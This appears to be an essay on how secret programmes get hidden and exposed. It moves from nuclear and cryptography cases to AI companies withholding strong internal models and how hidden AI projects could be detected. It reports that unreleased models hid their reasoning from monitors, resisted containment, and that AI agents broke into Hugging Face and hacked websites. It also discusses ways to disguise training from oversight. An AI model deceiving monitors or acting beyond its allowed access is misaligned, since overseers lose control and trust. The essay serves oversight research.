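South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was much smaller. About 400 people worked on it at any one time, and it cost 700 to 800 million rand, or $250 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. President F. W. de Klerk said it began in 1974. By 1989 it had produced six bombs.

Outsiders found out early that South Africa was working on a bomb. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. One US official was "99 percent certain" of the site's purpose, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. South Africa cancelled the test under international pressure but continued its bomb programme. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites a 1983 US intelligence report on the programme.

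South Africa hid what it had actually built much better. Its government dismantled the bombs before joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. According to Kelley (2020), an American nuclear weapon engineer, the first official sign of them was the hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that the government then had to declare. South African History Online reports that the government had hoped never to admit the programme, but international scrutiny made that impossible. De Klerk told parliament about it in March 1993. In written answers recorded in the UK Parliament's *South Africa*, the British prime minister, John Major, said he had learned of the six devices from that speech.

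Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who were already in the country. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. One method used calutrons, machines that separate the isotopes with large electromagnets, which the Manhattan Project had run at Oak Ridge. Western specialists thought the technique was obsolete and were not looking for it. Iraq could also make much of the equipment itself, so it needed fewer suspicious imports.

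The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year, but its job was to check the material Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists did secret enrichment research in other buildings at the same site. The secret programme employed thousands of people and probably cost billions of dollars, though estimates vary widely. Its purchases gave some clues, such as the parts suitable for nuclear detonators that British customs officers seized at Heathrow in March 1990.

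When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its list of targets. Inspectors later found about twenty. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the war described Iraq's calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. It hid a rushed attempt to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

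### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept a mathematical idea secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, realised that they might not need to. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he took only a few minutes to prove such a system was possible, and he wrote it up in an internal paper in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product. Anyone can use that number to encode a message, but decoding it requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from their product. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson described a different method.

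Three mathematicians did most of this work, at the cost of their salaries. They built nothing that anyone could photograph, and the secret did not leak significantly. It lost its value because two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, had the same idea and published it in 1976. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes an internal memorandum from that October concluding that the technique was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

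GCHQ continued to hide that it had invented public-key cryptography first. According to *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999), Diffie suspected this by the early 1980s, after the NSA's director claimed that his own agency had made the discovery. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked him outright how he had invented it, but Ellis deflected the question. GCHQ confirmed the story in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

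Secrecy seems to have deprived the British of much of the benefit of their discovery. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory; an academic could have asked anyone in the world. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had discovered, because armies distribute keys down a chain of command and rarely need to write to strangers. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of arms control equipment first learned of digital signatures, which grew out of the same idea, from *Scientific American*.

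### The five cases side by side

| Programme and start | People and cost | First strong clue outside | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | 125,000 at peak; $2 billion | 1942–43: spies, missing papers | 1945, after 3 years |
| Biopreparat, 1971 | 30,000–40,000, in a complex of 60,000–70,000; cost unknown | 1979: accident; 1989: defector | 1992, after 21 years |
| South African bomb, 1974 | 400 at a time; about $250 million | 1977: test site | 1993, after 19 years |
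| Iraqi enrichment, about 1982 | Thousands; probably billions of dollars | 1990: purchases; 1991: defector | 1991, after 9 years |
| Public-key cryptography, 1970 | Three main inventors; salaries | 1976: others rediscovered it | 1997, after almost 28 years |

Small teams help keep a programme secret, as GCHQ's did, but size explains less than one might expect. South Africa's programme had 400 people and was discovered in three years, because it wanted to test a bomb and needed a deep shaft in open country to do so. The Soviet programme had 60,000 people and kept outsiders uncertain for most of two decades. A good cover seems to have mattered more than a small staff, since a vaccine factory has an obvious innocent purpose, unlike a shaft in the Kalahari.

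Compartments worked well at limiting what most people could reveal, but they did much less to stop leaks from the few who knew a lot. Pasechnik ran an institute, Alibek was second in command of the whole organisation, and the Soviet spies at Los Alamos worked on the bomb itself. The Manhattan Project's historians also thought that threats of punishment had done less to keep people quiet than patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, motives that a government can't count on in peacetime.

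Political events decided when most of these secrets officially ended. De Klerk wanted South Africa to be a normal country again, the Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq lost a war. Discovery by outsiders was never enough to end the work, much as Iklé had warned. The Soviet Union built a bigger plant after an accident, and South Africa continued its programme without a test after losing its test site.

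### Programmes nobody has found

Everyone who estimates how long secrets last has to work from the ones that came out. That makes secrecy look weaker than it is, even if every secret comes out in the end. Suppose 20 programmes all began 20 years ago, and each has the same chance of exposure every year, so that an average secret lasts 20 years. About 13 of them would be public by now. If m is the true average and T the number of years since they began, the average among the exposed programmes is

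m − T / (e^(T/m) − 1) = 20 − 20 / (e − 1) ≈ 8.4 years.

A historian who looked only at those 13 would think that secrets last less than half as long as they do. The error is worse if some programmes are never discovered, because those have no effect on the historian's figures.

GCHQ's case suggests that some state programmes have never been revealed. If the agency had not disclosed its work in 1997, the only evidence available to outsiders would have been a rumour and a difficult conversation in a pub. South Africa's bombs might also have remained a matter of speculation if the country had not had to account for so much enriched uranium.

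Outsiders occasionally get to search a country for reasons that have little to do with what they had already detected, which provides a partial check. Allied teams that entered Germany in 1945 found a much smaller atomic project than they had feared. Inspectors in Iraq in 1991 found a much larger one than expected. After the 2003 invasion they found no active programme, although the United States and Britain had gone to war partly because they were sure there was one. These searches are too few to give a rate, and they cover only countries that lost a war. But they show that intelligence agencies make large mistakes in both directions, so their failure to report a secret programme is only weak evidence that a country doesn't have one.

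Choosing famous cases also biases the average the other way. Projects that other governments discover early tend to end while still small, and few people remember them. Taiwan's nuclear weapons work ended in 1988, after a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States and the US government insisted that Taiwan shut it down. A fair sample would include more such projects and bring the average back down by an unknown amount.

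### What carries over to AI

Most of the Manhattan Project's employees built and ran factories. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most. An AI project can have the design team without the factories, because it can buy or rent what other companies have made. It therefore doesn't need hundreds of thousands of workers, but it does depend on outside suppliers who know what they have sold. Iraq could fall back on building old-fashioned magnets at home, but no secret project can make its own advanced chips. Procurement should therefore be a better clue for AI than it was for Iraq, at least when the buyer is new. It is a poor clue when a company already owns a million chips.

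AI projects are easier to disguise than the earlier programmes, because the same data centre can train a customer service assistant one month and a hacking tool the next while looking identical from the outside. They also mostly lack the physical traces that helped expose the older cases. Enriched uranium leaves particles that an inspector can pick up on a cloth, and anthrax left victims downwind, but training a model leaves no such residue. An AI system could still cause an accident that exposed its makers, but investigators would have to work out which model was responsible and who had trained it.

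Flyorov's clue would be weaker today. He could infer something from the missing papers because physicists normally published their results. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a rival would learn almost nothing if they published a little less. Rivals might still notice if well-known researchers disappeared from conferences and company staff lists.

Spies could do more damage to a secret AI project than they did to the atomic bomb project. Soviet agents obtained excellent descriptions of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants, and it did not test a weapon until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model. A state might therefore hide an AI project from its own citizens and still lose the result to a rival, as the United States partly did in the 1940s.

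GCHQ's experience is probably the closest parallel for a new training method, which a few people can devise without leaving any trace outside their computers. GCHQ's lead lasted six years because few academics worked on cryptography then. Thousands of researchers now work on AI, and the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months for frontier capabilities suggests that leads would be much shorter.

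The largest difference between these weapons programmes and a secret AI project is how long the secret has to last. South Africa and the Soviet Union had to hide their weapons for as long as they kept them. A state developing a dangerous model would have to hide it for perhaps two years, or only months if it took over an existing data centre. In the four weapons programmes, foreign governments took between one and eight years to get their first strong clue, and usually longer to be sure. AI secrets may well leak faster, since the researchers know exactly what they are making and often change employers. But they would have to leak several times faster than most of the weapons secrets did for a rival to count on finding out during training.

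## Companies that keep their strongest models to themselves

The most likely form of secret AI project is a leading company hiding how good its newest model is. The company's leaders only have to keep quiet, whereas the weapons programmes had to hide factories, test sites or purchases.

### Unreleased models in 2026

The best-documented case is a model Anthropic calls Model 2, which the company disclosed on 14 August 2026 in a 186-page risk report assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but its staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and work by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

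*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, compares Model 2, an internal model, with Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, or about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. A general index can therefore make an internal model look ordinary when it is unusually good at helping to build its successor. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

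By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have grown. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

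OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training one recent model to improve security.

These sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge from her article how large the gap is. But there is public evidence that a gap exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

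### How much of the research AI already does

An internal model matters most if it speeds up the development of the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest model, though some researchers had developed theirs in conversation with the company's coding agent.

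Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and none was fully autonomous.

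METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside in October. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the internal models.

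OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### The argument that a company could pull far ahead unseen

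An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon surpass people at almost everything. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) argues that a company could go through one without the public knowing. The essay calls this somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

Companies release their best models today because customers and investors reward them for it. Once a model can do AI research, the company may gain more by using it than by selling it, and a release would give competitors the same help. Even an announcement might make them race harder. A foreign state that stole the model could close most of the gap, which would give the company a reason to keep any information about it secret. Its leaders may also fear that their own government would shut the project down, force it to slow, or nationalise the company.

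Big engineering projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. But if AI agents do most of the work, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of agents. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it within a year. The chance that nobody reveals it in that year is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 people, and about 60 per cent with 50.

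That calculation probably overstates the benefit of a small staff. The defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme were senior managers, and replacing junior engineers with AI removes the people who could reveal the least.

Finally, the paper argues that nobody would see a sudden change in the data centres, because they look the same whatever they run. Most of the construction would also be finished before the rapid progress began. If that progress took only a few months, the public might not react in time.

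Progress could be smooth inside the company and still look abrupt from outside, according to a reply to one commenter who doubted that capability would jump so abruptly. If a company releases its models after a delay of d months, and progress runs at s times its old speed, the public is behind by s × d months of progress at the old rate. With a six-month delay, that gap is six months at the old speed, a year at double speed and two and a half years at five times the speed.

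Something like this happened on a small scale in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company's chart shows a gain of about 8 points in the two months since its previous leading model, which had usually taken six months.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that there may be no intelligence explosion to hide. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than well-known forecasts predicted. He may be right, but the doubled speed METR estimates is enough to leave outsiders well behind even without an explosion.

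Money is a more practical obstacle. A company can raise billions of dollars more easily if it shows investors its best work, and it may need customers' conversations to train its models. The essay answers that the company can keep selling weaker models, as Anthropic did while its staff used Model 2. Investors give companies a reason to publicise impressive results, such as a famous proof, but much less reason to publicise alarming ones. Anthropic is now listed, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day Mills's article appeared, though the article may not have been the cause.

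Leaks are common. According to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Model Leaked, Reveals Major Capability Jump with Security Concerns*, Fortune learned of Mythos from a publicly accessible data store before Anthropic announced it, and the company blamed human error. The essayist replies that people might dismiss a leaker's claims as more AI hype. Commenters suggested that internal papers or records of the model at work would be more convincing, but whether an employee can safely hand those over depends on the whistleblower channels available. The objection about hype also looks weaker than it did in 2025. After Mills's article, a senator called further delay indefensible and a congressman said the public should hear from the employees directly.

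AI agents can reveal a secret project by causing an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. The attack alerted outsiders to work they could not otherwise see, much as the anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk did. A company that replaces people with AI may have fewer potential whistleblowers, but it may also have more accidents that could expose its work.

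Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out too. AI Frontiers lists some early lapses: a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The likelihood of discovery weakens the case for secrecy, since a government gains less from hiding a project its rivals already know about. The public would benefit little, because a foreign agency that learns the secret has no reason to publish it.

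Finally, although large data centres are visible from space, OpenAI's records suggest that an observer could learn little by watching them. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. On those figures, total chip use in the training workloads it analysed fell by only about 2 per cent.

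An analyst could instead compare a company's computing power with what its customers seem to use, and look for a gap that internal use would explain, but the gap may be too small to notice. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. If 1,000 researchers averaged $8,000 a day, that would pay for about 98,000 rented H100s, less than 6 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A full intelligence explosion would presumably use far more, but the analyst would still need to know how much computing power each model takes and how many people use it, and companies publish neither.

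The objections show that a company would find it hard to hide the existence of a stronger model. They give much less reason to think it couldn't hide how strong the model is, at least for the few months that the argument requires.

### What outsiders would have to be told

For this secrecy to end, outsiders would need to know what the company's better model can do and how the company uses it, not just that it exists. They would also need some way to check what the company tells them.

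| What outsiders need to know | What companies volunteered in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal model is strongest, and since when | Anthropic disclosed Model 2 | Prompt notice of later models |
| What it can do | Some test scores | Tests that still register improvement |
| What it does inside the company | Number of agents and share of actions blocked | A full account of incidents and of the systems it can reach |
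| How much it speeds up research | Task success rates at OpenAI; share of work led by Claude at Anthropic | Measures that outsiders can compare between companies |
| Whether the answers are true | METR's examination of Anthropic | Regular outside access, with fewer redactions |

Companies usually describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic publishes one each time it releases a model, so a model that stays internal may never get one. Risk reports help fill that gap, but they appear only every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report covered events up to 15 July. If the next one has the same one-month lag, a model finished on 16 July could go unmentioned for four to seven months. If research has doubled in speed, that is equivalent to 8 to 14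 months of progress at the old rate.

Companies also make mistakes about their own models and safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report during that gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the report's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. Representative Greg Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered whether there were others.

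Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures. A company that published nothing would look better, which is a weakness of any voluntary system.

Even accurate figures can be hard to interpret. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much before it doubled the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed, guessing that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough, and called for more credible internal measurements. METR attempted such a measurement six months later, but the public version left out the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

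Both companies want more disclosure. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to report publicly how much AI is speeding up its own development, which existing legal duties to report internal use leave largely unspecified. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. That would go further than any published report, provided the evaluators can tell the public when they disagree with the company.

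### The case for withholding

Releasing a dangerous model can be worse than keeping it private. Anthropic at first judged Mythos too dangerous for the general public because it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. By late May the company had improved its safeguards enough to plan a wide release, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It then released one new model in two forms. One of them, Fable 5, is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, according to the system card (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought that without such safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts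 customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Delaying a model's release is useful if defenders use the time. AI Frontiers calls this time an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms can use the new model to repair software before attackers have anything as good. The buffer lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which takes a matter of months for hacking capabilities.

The case for withholding is strongest for model weights, because a developer that publishes them can't later revoke access or repair the safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models reply that irrevocable access is an advantage, because no single company can decide who uses the models. Critics add that Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from restrictions on their competitors. That commercial motive is real,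 but a developer still couldn't recall a hacking tool once it was published.

A company can withhold a model without hiding that it exists. Anthropic told the public about Model 2 in the same report that said it was withholding the model. Companies have better reasons to keep the weights, the training methods and the details of unrepaired software flaws secret. Thieves can learn what is worth stealing, and rivals what is possible, even from a general description, so a company may want to share some results only with outside evaluators or government reviewers, such as those at the National Security Agency.

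A company that stops releasing models but keeps training them increases its hidden lead. Anthropic did not broadly slow its development when it held back Model 2. Withholding a model also does not prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The pause applied to its latest models intended for release.

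## How a hidden project would come to light

The traces a project leaves depend on what it is hiding. A new site needs a building, electricity, chips and staff, and someone outside the project supplies each of them. A known company hiding a capability already has all four, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about that capability by watching the company's buildings or purchases. They have to hear about it from someone who has seen the model at work.

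### Satellite images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large AI data centre needs so much cooling equipment that some of it sits on the roof or the surrounding ground. From above, the equipment looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Analysts also look for a line of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has lorries around its edges instead of this equipment.

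Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips at a site from a picture. An analyst counts and measures the cooling fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from that works out how much power the computers inside use. The analyst then infers the likely type and number of chips from what the owner was buying at the time. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a local permit.

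The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, far too much for a building of that size. Even a correct power figure leaves computing capacity uncertain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power but computing capacity equal to only 81,000 H100s, about half the number that the same power could run.

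In July 2026 *How to Catch a GPU* reported that Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15 per cent figure was already old, since 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gives the same share for November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. Epoch AI, a non-profit working mostly from public evidence, therefore roughly tripled its coverage in a year, and a government with its own satellites could presumably do better.

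Most of the remaining computing power is probably not hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest and newest sites first, mainly in the United States, and Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites are in China.

A more serious weakness is that Epoch AI usually hears of a site from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database before looking for it in satellite images. A secret project would try to stay out of all three sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

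Overhead images are much better for checking a site that someone has already pointed out than for finding an unknown one. In Memphis, for example, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

Unlike most other evidence, images can reveal a large site while it is still under construction, before training starts.

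### The size at which a site disappears

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The figure comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but detection should get harder somewhere around that size because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

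| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite picture shows | What else has similar electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | Cold stores, hospitals, telephone exchanges |
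| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | Mid-size businesses, which number in the millions |

Electricity companies know which customers draw a lot of power steadily, day and night, as data centres do. An investigator needs their cooperation to see the records, and the records alone rarely identify the customer's business. A large, steady load could be a cryptocurrency mine, for instance. The United States has at least 137 of these, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts. If a screening test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 100 to 300 false leads, not counting those from other kinds of business.

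Measuring a known site's power use more closely can sometimes distinguish training from other work. In the tests reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the most effective disguise still escaped detection after a day in only about one run in seven, and it nearly doubled the computing required. Dispersed or deliberately concealed computing is harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

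The satellite detection limit of 10,000 H100s matters more as training needs less computing. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. If the computing needed to reach the same level falls by a factor of three each year, the run drops below the limit after about two and a half years. At a factor of 16 it takes one year, and at a factor of 60 about eight months. Satellites are therefore quite a good way to notice an outsider trying to match the frontier, but a poor way to notice one content to be a year or two behind it.

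Research into better training methods can be even smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at a larger scale.

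### Counting chips

Chip records do not depend on the size of a building. Epoch AI starts with the sales that chipmakers report, then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases to assign the chips to owners. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million this way. (These totals appear to be in H100-equivalents, although *How to Catch a GPU* calls them chips.) Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and 3.4 million to owners it lists only as "Other".

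Owners are usually in the "Other" group because they are too small to list separately. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the newer cloud companies are probably the most important members, and that there are at least dozens of them. The group also includes laboratories and ordinary businesses that bought their own chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that about a million chips will stay unaccounted for, so the records could miss a hidden cluster of up to that size. Errors in the data can be about as large. In April, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "Other" group by around a million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026).

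It is also much easier to find out who owns a chip than who uses it. Epoch AI counts chips that a developer rents as the cloud company's, and it has estimated actual use for only five developers. The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing they buy, so it is best placed to notice a project that runs on rented chips. But it might not recognise the project as dangerous, since thousands of innocent customers buy the same service.

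Customs records offer a partly separate check, though they are less helpful when an importer lies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that uses these records to estimate which countries the world's AI chips are in.

### What smuggled chips reveal

Chip smuggling is the best real-world test of how much computing power can escape notice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments, the chipmakers and many journalists have been looking for violations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless got 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's total and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

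Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. That is almost all of the smuggling if the true total is near the bottom of the range, but only about a fifth if it is near the top. At the central estimate, a little more than half is still unknown to the public, enough for three clusters of 100,000 H100s.

Nobody has directly measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI made one estimate of the total from indictments and press investigations, assuming that these reveal about 25 per cent of the chips that leave legal channels. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent (10 to 60 in a footnote) and drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sells, and gave 700,000.

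The agreement is encouraging, although both ranges are very wide. Earlier estimates are also similar, but they add less support than independent estimates would. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from that work.

The largest cases of alleged chip smuggling show what investigators can notice. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap raised the alarm but did not show where the other 50,000 chips had gone, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet those 2,400 chips are still on Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling.

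Public records alone reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement notices and Asian trade data. It found 50 suspicious shipments and 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes, together worth about $15 million, whereas a single US indictment alleges $2.5 billion. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

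These rates do not apply directly to a secret AI project. The detection rate for projects could be higher, because selling the chips is legal inside China and the smugglers had to deceive only one side of the border, while a project in the United States or Europe would have to deceive the police, tax officials and suppliers where it worked. The rate could also be lower, because finding out that chips are missing does not reveal who is training a model on them.

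### Money, hiring and spies

A project that spends hundreds of millions of dollars leaves records with banks, investors, suppliers and tax offices. These records show who paid whom, but not what the customer used the computing for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, mainly by people and organisations that an agency already suspects. Financial intelligence is much less useful for finding an unknown project, because a final training run that costs $130 million is about 0.02 per cent of what the biggest US technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

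Hiring may be more revealing because fewer people, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, have skills relevant to frontier development. Rivals might notice if a few well-known researchers disappeared, but they would be less likely to notice the disappearance of 50 good engineers unknown outside the field.

Spying can expose even a project that uses very few chips, because one intercepted message or one talkative engineer can be enough. Spies and defectors supplied the best evidence about several of the secret weapons programmes. But an agency has to know whom to watch, and an AI project gives it fewer leads than a weapons factory does. Intercepting a data centre's internet traffic is of limited help, because most of the communication between chips during training stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling machinery have to be close to the site, so they can only confirm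 an existing suspicion.

US intelligence agencies face legal limits on spying on Americans, so a foreign intelligence service may learn about a private American project before the US government does.

### Four methods that each miss half

These methods look much stronger in combination. Suppose that satellites, electricity records, chip records and spying each miss half of all secret projects, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all four miss a given project is

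0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent.

In practice the failures are not independent, because a project that is hard to find in one way is often hard to find in others. Suppose instead that half of all projects are easy to find, so that each method misses 20 per cent of them, and the other half are difficult, so that each method misses 80 per cent. Each method still misses half of all projects on average. But the chance that all four miss is now

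0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.21,

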